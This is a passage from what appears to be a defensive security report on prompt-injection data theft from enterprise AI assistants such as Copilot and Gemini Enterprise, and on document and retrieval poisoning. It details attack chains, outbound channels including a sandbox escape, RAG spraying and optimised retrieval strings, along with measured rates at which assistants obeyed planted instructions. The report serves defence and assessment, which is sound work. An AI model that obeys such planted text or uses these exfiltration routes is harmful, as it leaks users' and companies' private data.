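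All three chains began with an email from outside. The victim did not need to open it. Copilot read it while handling a normal request, such as one for help managing the inbox. Microsoft's XPIA protections again failed to stop the attack.

Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement", the researchers explain in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Copilot then treated the email as having authority over its actions and sent information out without asking the employee.

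If models mainly learn to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect, we would expect this, because a stated requirement doesn't look like a command. The comparison between the two versions of the instruction is a good reason to include ordinary office language in any test. But the quoted passage gives no success rate for either version, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often Copilot complied.

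ReLeak could reach emails, documents, financial information and anything else the victim's permissions covered. Ravia's account of EchoLeak focuses on what was in the context at the time, whereas Infosecurity Magazine describes ReLeak as manipulating Copilot into retrieving confidential information and then sending it. This difference may be partly in the wording, since EchoLeak could also take material that Copilot had fetched. But an assistant that can start new searches on its own puts more at risk than the passages it retrieved for the original question, so an assessor should list everything the assistant could open.

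### ReLeak: three ways out

The chains differed in how the data left.

In one of them, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, much as in EchoLeak. This time Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched the address, which passed the information to the attacker's server. The content security policy on Copilot's page did not stop this because it restricts only which sites the browser may contact. Ravia reproduces the policy as it stood during the 2025 attack, with Bing already on the list of permitted sites, although TechRadar writes that Microsoft introduced the policy after EchoLeak.

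In another chain, Copilot created a file that contained an address with confidential information in it, and the file went into OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage services. A background service that inspects saved files then visited the address, so the browser did not need to load anything. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave even after the chat had ended, so an employee who noticed something odd and closed the window might not have prevented the leak.

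The remaining chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the assistant write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. According to TechRadar, however, the restriction depended on settings inside the sandbox that routed the programs' traffic through an intermediary, and code that Copilot wrote could remove those settings and connect directly to the internet.

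In August 2026, Knight (2026) reported in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that another team, Rubrik Zero Labs, had used a single Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

Each of the three chains worked independently, and although an attacker could in principle have combined them, the researchers did not demonstrate all three together. Independence is bad enough for the defender, because closing one channel leaves the others open. That was the actual situation for several weeks, as the dates of the fixes show:

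| Attack | Identifier | Severity (CVSS) | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated documents | CVE-2026-124132 | Not public | Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, image request through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | Not public | Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

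The sandbox fix therefore took between 28 and 50 days, and the Bing fix between 87 and 109. EchoLeak took between 90 and 150 days to fix, if the month given for the fix is right. Microsoft may have become faster, but the two slower ReLeak fixes took about as long as the shortest estimate for EchoLeak.

When Infosecurity Magazine covered ReLeak, Microsoft had published details only of the sandbox vulnerability, which it rated as high severity. The other two identifiers were reserved, meaning they had been assigned but their full records had not yet been published. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor TechRadar quotes a Microsoft statement about ReLeak, so Microsoft's known response consists of the three fixes and the one published record. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

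### What Microsoft fixed and what came back

Microsoft said in 2025 that it had fixed EchoLeak, but accounts of ReLeak disagree about whether the old route through Teams was still open. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico report that the new image chain used Bing as the relay. TechRadar reports that the relay was Teams, and describes Teams as still susceptible.

Either way, the method still worked after the fix. In both years, a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact fetched an outside address on someone else's behalf. SearchLeak, which came between the two attacks, did the same. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that it sent stolen data through Bing's image search. Microsoft assigned that vulnerability an identifier on 4 June 2026, almost two months before Cato's first ReLeak report. More than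 a year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's list of allowed services therefore still included one that would fetch an address for an outsider. This doesn't prove that a repair failed, because SearchLeak and ReLeak may have used different functions of Bing.

Copilot's refusal of a direct instruction may be an improvement, but comparing the two attacks can't establish that. The EchoLeak researchers had also disguised their instructions to get past the classifiers, and Ravia does not report what happened to an undisguised version, so Copilot might already have refused one in 2025. In both attacks, an instruction written as normal office business got through.

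The document and code channels had no counterpart in EchoLeak. They depend on Copilot saving a file or running a program, not just writing an answer. Cato's researchers write that the "familiar weakness gains more ways out" as Copilot gains more ways to act.

### Is "too little progress" a fair verdict?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells protection for AI systems and customers have less reason to buy it if they believe Microsoft has the problem under control. Microsoft fixed all three vulnerabilities and published one of them with a high severity rating, which supports Cato's account of the attacks but not its conclusion about progress.

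Without the number of failed attempts, nobody can tell how hard Cato's attacks were to achieve. If a disguised instruction worked once in ten attempts in 2025 and once in ten thousand in 2026, Microsoft would have made a great deal of progress, but Cato could still have published the same three chains. Even a low success rate may not be very reassuring, because Cato's use of AI agents suggests that attackers don't have to write each attempt by hand. A real attacker would, however, risk attracting attention by sending thousands of strange emails.

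Researchers found these flaws and Microsoft fixed them before any known theft, which counts somewhat in Microsoft's favour. But the lack of known victims is evidence of how attackers have behaved so far more than of how secure the product is. Criminals may have had easier ways to steal the same data, such as ordinary phishing.

If David C is right that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection, it would be unreasonable to condemn Microsoft because one carefully written email still fooled the model, since no competitor could promise to prevent that. It is fairer to fault Microsoft for the outbound channels, which are conventional security problems that don't depend on how language models work. A sandbox that is supposed to have no network access should enforce that from outside, where code running inside it can't change the restriction. A background service that visits whatever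 address a document contains is another conventional problem.

So the verdict seems fair for the outbound channels, where other researchers' findings on Bing and the sandbox support it. But it goes beyond the evidence on the model's susceptibility to planted instructions. Cato showed that this weakness persists, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model's judgement, but did not show that it is as large as it was.

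### The same attack on a Google assistant

Copilot's problems might come from Microsoft's choices or from the underlying language model, which Ravia says was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak. A Google assistant is therefore a better comparison than another product built on OpenAI's models, because it uses Google's own.

Noma Security, which also sells AI security products, published such a case in December 2025 under the name GeminiJack. It concerned Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches the data sources a company connects to it and is separate from Gemini in Workspace. According to Noma, an outsider could plant instructions in a shared Google document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant retrieved the planted instructions, followed them, and searched the company's connected data. It then put what it found into the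 address of an outside image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the product from Vertex AI Search, a search service that had shared part of the same process. These changes went beyond removing one bad link, which suggests that Google saw the assistant's handling of retrieved text as part of the problem.

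GeminiJack makes it hard to blame Microsoft or OpenAI alone. The two companies used different models and different software, yet the attack followed nearly the same steps in both. Willison had already written in 2025 that researchers had found this general pattern, in which planted text causes a model to put private data into a web address, in "a dozen different products". A company therefore can't escape the problem just by changing supplier, and it should ask the same questions about any assistant that reads outside mail. We can't tell from that count whether one vendor's assistant is more resistant than another's.

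| Question | EchoLeak | ReLeak | GeminiJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the index? | Anyone who can email the employee | Anyone who can email the employee | Anyone who can share a document with an employee or send an invitation or email |
| What makes the text enter the context? | The employee asks about a topic that the email appears to cover | Copilot processes the email while handling a normal request | An employee runs a search that matches the planted text |
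| What private data is there or reachable? | The conversation, material fetched through Microsoft Graph, and the names of the user and organisation | Emails, documents, financial information and other data the employee may access | Data in the sources the company has connected, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs |
| Which outbound channels exist? | An image request that Teams relays | An image request that Bing relays; a generated document whose address a background service visits; code that connects to the internet from the sandbox | An image request from the employee's browser |

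## Deciding which email to index and recording where it came from

A company can decide which outside emails its assistant searches, even though it can't stop strangers from sending them. Anyone who builds an assistant can choose which messages to index. Customers of a finished product have less choice. For example, the setting that keeps SharePoint sites out of Copilot's index doesn't cover mail, so administrators have to rely on rules that make Copilot ignore certain messages. Leaving a message out of the index is safer, because a search can return an indexed message if the rule that hides it fails.

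### Four ways to treat outside email

The simplest choice is to index everything, and Copilot indexes outside email by default unless an administrator changes the setting. The assistant can then answer questions about customers, suppliers and job applicants. But it can also retrieve a stranger's message when an employee asks about something internal, such as parental leave.

An index can leave out junk mail and quarantined mail, which the mail filter considers dangerous and holds outside the mailbox. The drawbacks are small. The assistant will miss the occasional real invoice that the filter misjudged, and the index has to drop a message that someone later moves to junk. The protection is modest because it only works on messages the filter recognises, and the EchoLeak email reached the mailbox. Customers also can't assume that Copilot ignores junk mail. A forum user replying to mike_lenart_ma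 (2024), *Does CoPilot 365 read "blocked" emails, spam, etc.?*, reported that Copilot could summarise a message in the junk folder but could not draft a response to it. That was one informal test more than two years ago, so an administrator should repeat it.

Leaving out all outside email protects much more but makes the assistant much less useful, especially to people in sales or purchasing. Microsoft has offered this option in preview since June 2026. According to Wombatech's *Learn about using Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention to protect interactions*, a third-party copy of Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft's rule compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and does not inspect the message body. Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) says many companies will not want to lose their partners' email, and suggests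 applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives.

A builder can also index outside email separately and have the assistant search it only when the user's question calls for it. The assistant would search only internal material for "What is our parental leave policy?" but would search both indexes for "What did the insurance broker quote us?" Suppose a hostile message would otherwise come up for 10% of an employee's questions, and one question in five calls for outside email. If whether a question calls for outside email is unrelated to whether it would bring up the hostile message, the exposure rate falls to 2%. With a compliance rate of 50%, the attack then succeeds on 1% of the employee's questions instead of 5%. An adaptive attacker would do better by writing about invoices and deliveries, which people look for in outside email.

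The assistant must search outside email only when the user explicitly asks it to or presses a button. If the model could decide to search after reading retrieved text, an attacker could trigger the search by planting instructions in a forwarded message. Employees will sometimes have to ask twice, and someone has to maintain two indexes. Even so, this seems the best starting point for a new assistant because it keeps outside email out of the results for most internal questions while leaving it searchable.

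### What sender authentication establishes

The software has to identify outside email before it can treat it differently. The address in the From line proves little by itself, because a sender can put any address there. Three standards let the receiving server check the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the list for the domain in the message's return address, which may differ from the From address that the employee sees.
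- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. If it is valid, someone with the signing domain's private key signed the message, and nobody has since changed the parts that the signature covers.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the visible address. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner can also ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

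A DMARC pass therefore establishes that the domain in the From line authorised the message. This helps against an outsider who forges the finance director's address, but it doesn't show that the content is safe. An attacker can pass every check by registering a new domain and setting up all three standards correctly, or by sending from a supplier's account they have taken over.

Passing DMARC also doesn't give the author of an email any authority over the employee's assistant. The unknown consultant who asked for headcount figures could pass DMARC at her own firm's domain, and the assistant should still send her nothing. A failed check is a good reason to trust a message less, but outside email that passes should remain untrusted.

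Microsoft's documentation describes its exclusion rule as a comparison of domains and does not mention SPF, DKIM or DMARC authentication results. If a forged message using a company's own domain reached the mailbox, the rule might count it as internal. The company should therefore make sure its mail system rejects such forgeries before it relies on the rule.

### How a supplier's sentence comes to look internal

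Suppose a manager receives an email from a printing firm's account that gives new bank details and asks for all outstanding invoices to be paid into the new bank account. The message passes DMARC whether the firm wrote it or a criminal sent it after hijacking the firm's email account.

The manager forwards it to a colleague with "FYI, can you update the supplier page?" The colleague pastes the sentence into a SharePoint page. A month later, someone in accounts asks Copilot where to pay the printer and saves the answer in a Word file of payment instructions.

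| Stage | Who supplied the claim | Author on record | Does Microsoft's outside-email rule exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | The supplier | The supplier | Yes |
| Forwarded email | The supplier | The manager | No, because the manager's domain is internal |
| Chunk from the middle of the forward | The supplier | The manager, or nobody | No |
| SharePoint page | The supplier | The colleague | No, because it isn't an email |
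| Saved answer | The supplier, reworded by Copilot | The employee in accounts | No, because it isn't an email |

The entries after the first are inferences from how the rule works, and an administrator can check them with a harmless message.

More people can retrieve the sentence as the record of its origin disappears. At first it could come up only in the manager's searches, but once it is on the SharePoint page, it can come up for anyone with access to the site. Microsoft indexes new documents on shared sites daily. The sentence also looks more reliable there, because a careful employee would check an email about new bank details against a company page on supplier payments.

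### What a planted document did to Copilot in 2024

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested what a false document in SharePoint could do. The attacker, an employee of an invented company, shared a false sales report with a director. When the director asked about sales, Copilot gave the figures from both the false report and the genuine one, with links to each. The contradiction would probably have made him suspicious.

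The researchers then added a sentence claiming that the false report took precedence over other documents, and Copilot gave only the false figures. Another sentence made it leave out the citation, and a claim that the report was confidential made it refuse to answer, even though the genuine report was still available. With 100 to 500 genuine documents on the same topic, the claim of precedence took between 74 seconds and almost seven minutes to affect the answers.

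Copilot kept using the false report for 42 seconds on average after the researchers deleted it, or 74 seconds if they deleted the false text but kept the document. The false figures last longer if the director puts Copilot's answer into his own document, where they remain under his name after the attacker has deleted the original.

This attacker needed an account inside the company. The supplier did not, because two helpful employees moved his sentence into SharePoint for him.

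These results don't show how often Copilot would obey the same sentences today, but ReLeak showed that it still followed some planted instructions in 2026. Since the ConfusedPilot experiments, Microsoft has added ways to keep material from Copilot. In November 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a rule to exclude files by sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a company applies to its documents. Microsoft (2025) extended the rule to email, and Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from April 2026 the rule would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them. These rules would not have stopped the false sales report, because a sensitivity label shows how widely people may share a document, not whether its contents are true.

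### A rule for carrying the origin through each step

To prevent this loss, a builder can apply one rule: **any text made from other texts takes the least trusted origin among them, and only a named person who has checked the content can raise it.** Text of unknown origin counts as outside text. For the supplier's sentence, the rule works as follows:

1. When the email arrives, the system records that it came from outside, along with the sender, the date and the authentication result.
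2. When the manager forwards it, "FYI, can you update the supplier page?" counts as internal and the rest stays outside. If the software can't find the boundary, the whole forward counts as outside.
3. When the system cuts the forward into chunks, it copies the record to every chunk.
4. When the colleague pastes the sentence into SharePoint, it stays outside until someone in accounts calls the supplier on a known number and records an approval. Any later edit to the sentence cancels the approval.
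5. When an employee saves Copilot's answer, the file takes the least trusted origin of everything in the model's context. The cited sources aren't enough, since both EchoLeak and ConfusedPilot made Copilot leave out the source it had used.

The system must store this record separately from the text, because the sender controls the text and can write "Approved by HR" in it. An outsider can also invent an earlier message from the finance director and quote it below their own. The system can therefore use quoted headers to lower its trust in a passage, but never to raise it. To confirm that a colleague wrote a quoted passage, the system should find the original in the company's mail store.

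Copying by hand is the hardest step to track because pasted text usually has no record of its source. The system can compare new pages with stored outside messages and flag long matches, but it will miss a sentence that someone has reworded.

Outlook can already do a simple version of the first step by marking outside messages with an "External" tag. itelio's *External email tag now supported in Inbox Rules* reports that employees have been able to sort mail by this tag since June 2026. The tag applies to a whole message, so it can't separate the manager's words from the supplier's.

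Engineers call this approach information flow control, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues observe that the work of managing labels has kept such systems out of practical use. The outside label also spreads. If one supplier's email causes a whole ten-page summary to be labelled as outside text, much of the company's writing may soon have the same label, and people will start approving documents without reading them. Labelling each paragraph separately slows the spread. A company could also begin with the pages where a false sentence would do the most harm, such as those on payments, passwords and staff policies.

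A record of where an email came from helps only if the assistant uses it when ranking passages and again when deciding whether to allow an action.

### Attachments, invitations and text that people can't see

An attachment should be labeled with the origin of the email it came in, and should keep that label when an employee saves the file. Otherwise a supplier's PDF will be treated as the employee's own document once she saves it to OneDrive. Wombatech's copy of the documentation refers to external emails but does not state whether the exclusion covers their attachments. An administrator can find out by sending a file that contains a distinctive phrase, keeping that phrase out of the email itself, and then asking Copilot about the phrase. Employees can also upload files directly into a prompt, and Microsoft's policy does not scan the contents of those files.

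Calendar invitations need the same treatment. A stranger can write the title, location and description, and some calendar programs add an invitation before the employee accepts it. The organiser can change the description later, so the system has to record the origin of each update. Microsoft's rule for sensitivity labels does not cover calendar invitations, and Microsoft's documentation does not mention them under the outside-email rule. GeminiJack showed that invitations can carry planted instructions, so an assessor should assume they are unprotected until a test shows otherwise.

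Since July 2026, employees have also been able to add email to another store, the Copilot notebook, according to itelio's *Outlook emails in Copilot Notebooks*. Each notebook holds up to 300 sources for Copilot to use. Administrators cannot turn off the option to add email.

An indexer can read text that the employee doesn't see. Formatting can hide words in an email, but a program that extracts plain text for the index may keep them. Many emails also contain both a formatted version and a plain one, so the employee may see one while the indexer reads the other. Attachments can contain comments, speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet columns.

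The safest approach is to index only the text a reader would see on the screen and to flag any message whose extracted text differs from it. Many flags will be false alarms because newsletters often include hidden text for the inbox preview line. Removing hidden text can't stop an attack written in visible text.

### What Microsoft and Google let administrators exclude

Microsoft's outside-email rule is part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of controls that companies mainly use to keep sensitive data from leaking. The rule is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, Copilot can't refer to outside emails, summarise them or use them in its answers, but employees can still read them. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) gives June 2027 as the general release date, postponed from January. The rule will have been in preview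 for a year by then. According to Microsoft's roadmap, it also covers agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Microsoft had planned something similar earlier. Ferreira (2025), in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces an April 2025 roadmap entry for a control over which emails Copilot could summarise, with a preview due that May. It isn't clear whether customers ever received the control.

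When Office365ITPros tested the current rule, Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule applies to both old and new messages, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question. Asböck shows in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that Copilot tells employees when it has withheld information.

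The rule also treats a sister company as external if it has its own Microsoft 365 environment, even when the corporate group has formally linked the two environments. Office365ITPros suggests restricting the rule to executives with an administrative unit, a defined group of accounts, but Microsoft's documentation states that Copilot policies do not support administrative units. An administrator should instead try choosing the users in the policy itself, as Asböck describes.

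The other exclusion controls mostly protect sensitive material from the assistant, which limits what an attack can steal but doesn't keep the attacker's text out. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes Restricted Content Discovery, which applies to whole sites. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* covers choosing data sources for Gemini in Workspace. Google also offers DLP rules for Gemini.

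| Control | What it keeps from the assistant | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: outside-email rule (preview) | Email from outside the company's domains | Checks only the sender's domain; changes take up to four hours |
| Microsoft: sensitivity-label rule | The contents of files and emails with chosen labels | Covers only email sent since 1 January 2025; an excluded item can still appear as a citation |
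| Microsoft: Restricted Content Discovery | A SharePoint site | Leaves the site in the index; users can still find files they own or used recently; changes can take over a week on sites with more than 500,000 items |
| Google: Workspace Intelligence sources | A whole source, such as Gmail | Changes take up to 48 hours; does not cover the Gemini app or NotebookLM |
| Google: DLP for Gemini | Content that the company defines as sensitive | Available only in some editions |

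In August 2026, Google also opened a beta in which Gemini labels Drive files automatically, so that DLP rules can act on the labels (Google, 2026). Google's controls in the table select material by source or sensitivity, whereas Microsoft's new rule selects it by sender. A Google customer who wants to exclude only outside email should ask Google whether another rule can do it, because turning Gmail off as a source would also exclude all email between colleagues.

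### An exclusion rule that failed

For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails with a "Confidential" label even where a company's policy should have prevented it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first noticed it on 21 January. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that the company began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. On 19 February the fix had not reached every customer.

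The harm seems to have been limited. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the users had written the affected messages themselves, and that nobody had gained access to anything they weren't already allowed to see. But a company that had excluded those messages to limit what an attack could reach did not have that protection, and its settings would have looked correct throughout.

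A simple test could have revealed the fault. Office365ITPros sent a message labeled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. The fix had already arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items was an obvious folder for Microsoft to check.

An administrator can test the outside-email rule in much the same way. They send a message containing an invented project name from a private account, give the rule four hours to take effect, and then ask Copilot about the project. The test should include a copy in each folder, an attachment, an invitation, a colleague's forward and the employee's own reply. The reply matters because it quotes the stranger's text but sits in Sent Items and comes from an internal address. It isn't clear whether a software change caused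 CW1226324 or the label rule had never worked in those two folders, so the administrator should test a rule before relying on it and repeat the test regularly in case an update breaks it.

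## Controlling which email is retrieved

Whenever an employee asks a question, the search ranks any outside email left in the index alongside internal documents. A hostile message can't affect the assistant until the search places it in the language model's context, so the people who build the search have a chance to lower the exposure rate before the model runs. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and some that looked effective failed once the attacker adapted.

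### How a chunk gets into the top K

The search system compares the embedding of the question, q, with the embedding of each chunk, c:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)

To get q · c, the system multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. It then divides by the product of their lengths, |q| and |c|, to get the cosine of the angle between them. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

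A chunk enters the top K if fewer than K other chunks score higher, so an attacker's email only has to outscore the chunk in K-th place, not the best internal document.

The formula measures only relevance, so a false leave policy can score about as high as a true one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that current systems often store little information about trust alongside the embeddings, so a relevant passage may be unsafe or out of date.

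### What a penalty on outside email does

One obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every outside email. Suppose an employee asks what the company and its largest customer agreed about a late delivery, and the assistant passes four chunks to the model (K = 4). The index holds four internal chunks on the subject, an email from the customer, and an email from an attacker who guessed that people would ask about late deliveries. The scores are invented, and bold marks the chunks that reach the model.

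| Chunk | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal 1 | **0.82** | **0.82** | **0.82** |
| Internal 2 | **0.79** | **0.79** | **0.79** |
| Customer's email | **0.78** | **0.73** | 0.70 |
| Attacker's email | **0.77** | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Internal 3 | 0.74 | **0.74** | **0.74** |
| Internal 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | **0.71** |

Without a penalty, the search retrieves both outside emails in place of two internal chunks. A penalty of 0.05 removes only the attacker's email, but only because the customer's email happened to score 0.01 higher. A penalty of 0.08 removes both, and the employee gets an answer that leaves out the customer's side. The penalty applies equally to both emails because their senders have the same label.

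An attacker can also benefit from the penalty. If they reword their email so that it scores 0.80, the smaller penalty reduces it to 0.75, and it is retrieved in third place. The penalty now excludes the customer's email, which drops to fifth at 0.73.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a released memory store for AI agents that has this weakness. It ranks items by a weighted sum of similarity, trust and three other factors. Trust runs from 0 for untrusted items to 1, with internal items at 0.7. If the other three factors are equal, an untrusted item outranks an internal one when its lead in similarity exceeds 0.7 × (weight of trust ÷ weight of similarity). For example, if trust has a weight of 0.1 and similarity 0.6, the lead must exceed about 0.12. Trust "cannot veto similarity" in such a sum, and in the released settings the margin was too small to have any effect.

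A builder can also multiply the similarity score instead of subtracting from it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity by a reliability value for its type of source. On a collection of 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the unreliable sources in that test could be identified from their metadata. In a company's mailbox, the customer and the attacker are both outside senders, and in the example above a multiplier of 0.9 would remove both.

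*TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives provenance more weight than relevance because attackers try to maximise relevance. Its trust score is 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency with other documents + 0.20 × relevance, and it drops any document that scores below 0.35. A document with a trusted label scores at least 0.45, so it is never dropped at this step. This protects genuine company pages, but it would also protect the supplier's false bank details if a colleague had pasted them into SharePoint without the outside label. Even a source with the lowest provenance value in the experiments, 0.1, could pass with full relevance and a consistency of 0.3.

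### RAG spraying: one email for many questions

In the example, the attacker guessed one subject. EchoLeak's researchers wanted their email to be retrieved for as many subjects as possible. Ravia calls their method "RAG spraying".

A short email usually becomes one chunk with one embedding, so only questions close to that embedding retrieve it. An attacker could research the employee and guess what she is likely to ask, but Ravia considers the resulting retrieval rate relatively poor. The attacker can instead spread many chunks across different subjects, either by sending several emails or by sending one long email that the system splits up. The EchoLeak team sent one long email with sections written as guides to different office subjects, such as onboarding new staff, common HR questions and leave of absence. Each section contained the same instructions, so the system could retrieve them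 with whichever section matched the employee's question.

As a hypothetical example, if one chunk were retrieved for 2% of an employee's questions, ten chunks on unrelated subjects could be retrieved for up to 20%. Each chunk would still have to outscore the internal documents on its subject.

The researchers had considered a more technical way of scattering the chunks but could not tune it because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. Plain headings were enough, so Microsoft's secrecy about its search system gave little protection against an attacker who could guess what office workers ask about.

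Builders could detect spraying, since a legitimate message rarely repeats the same block of text under a dozen headings. An indexer could limit the number of chunks it takes from any one outside message, or flag near-identical chunks. An attacker would probably respond by rewording each section or sending separate emails, which would at least give the mail filter more to detect.

### How often planted text reaches the model

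PoisonedRAG, a 2024 paper by Zou, Geng and colleagues, established the usual way of thinking about this problem. A planted text had to score high enough to enter the top K (the retrieval condition) and make the model give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These conditions correspond roughly to exposure and compliance, although PoisonedRAG planted false facts to corrupt answers to chosen questions, not to make an assistant take actions. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives PoisonedRAG's success rate as 90% on standard question-answering tests, though the models PoisonedRAG attacked are now old.

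Chang and colleagues examined the retrieval condition more thoroughly, using 11 public text collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. By their count, the collections ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted a single item containing an instruction for the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether the item reached the top five results.

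By itself, this text never reached the top five in any collection. The researchers then used an automated search to find a short string of words that would make the text more similar to the question, and put that string in front of it. With a three-token string, the planted text reached the top five for 28.4% of questions on average. The rate rose to 63.0% with five tokens and 94.1% with ten. The lowest rates at ten tokens were 74.0% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and 77.5% on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. Building a string cost as little as $0.21 per question in fees for a commercial embedding model.

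Competition from genuine documents affected whether the attack succeeded, while the size of the collection made no observable difference. The researchers measured competition by how similar the fifth-best genuine document was to the question, since this is the score an attacker has to beat. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, this score averaged 0.64 and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed.

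An index of ten million messages is no safer than a small one if only two of them concern parental leave. Several clear official pages on a subject make an attack harder, because the attacker's email has to outrank them. The easiest questions to attack are those that nobody in the company has written about. Lowering the scores of outside email does little to protect these questions, because the attacker's email can still be retrieved when the internal chunks are barely relevant.

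A better embedding model did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested eight, from small open models to commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and report near-perfect retrieval for all of them, although another of their tests gives 80% for OpenAI's model. The attacker's choice of model mattered more. Strings built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while strings built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

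### From retrieval to action: the Enron experiment

Chang and colleagues then tried the whole attack on real office email from the energy company Enron. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and 50 received messages and had a language model write ten questions from that history, such as how to correct an error in a deal entry. For each question, they planted one hostile email.

The assistant had tools for searching the mailbox, listing contacts, sending email and running Python programs. It often reworded the question before searching, for example shortening "How many deal discrepancies occur daily and what are the most common types?" to "deal discrepancies". This could have spoiled an attack built around the original wording, but the optimised emails still reached the top five in at least 98% of cases.

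The table gives success rates for the version that combined an optimised string with the user's question. Retrieval was almost certain, so these success rates are close to compliance rates.

| What the email tried to make the assistant do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only "Yes" | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the hostile instructions into an email | 18% | 64% |
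| Email every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that leaks a login key, single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run a program that leaks a login key, several agents | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost always emailed the user's contacts and almost never ran the program, so a single compliance rate for the model would have been misleading. Chang and colleagues suggest that it tended to refuse text that looked openly harmful but complete routine email work. An assessor should therefore test each action an assistant can take.

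GPT-4o ran the program in 2 to 4% of cases in the single-agent system, depending on how the researchers had written the email. The rate reached 80% in a system where one agent coordinated others that searched mail and ran code. The researchers' explanation, which is plausible, is that the agent running the code received only a request from another agent it had reason to trust, not the hostile email or the user's question. But the researchers also rewrote the hostile instructions for the multi-agent system, so the arrangement of agents may not account for the whole difference. GPT-4o mini's rate rose much less.

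The rates are a poor guide to what a present-day assistant would do, because GPT-4o is no longer a current model and ten questions from one mailbox are a small sample. The retrieval results may stay relevant longer, because embedding search still works the same way. But Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, without the word matching or re-ranking that many products add, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. Their attacker also knew each question in advance and built an email for it.

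### Why EchoLeak's plain text worked

Chang and colleagues found that unoptimised text was never retrieved, yet Copilot retrieved EchoLeak's email, which consisted of ordinary headings and instructions. This seems to be because each chunk of EchoLeak's email named a subject that employees ask about. The study's text was a bare command with no subject, so it was unlikely to resemble a question about finance or medicine.

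Other results in the same study support this. In a comparison with PoisonedRAG, Chang and colleagues planted false statements that were relevant to the question, without adding an optimised string. The statements reached the top five results for 46% of questions in one collection, 56% in another and 100% in a third. In the Enron experiment, copying the user's question into the hostile email got it into the top five every time for most of the attacks, and 56 to 63% of the time for the one that tried to replicate itself.

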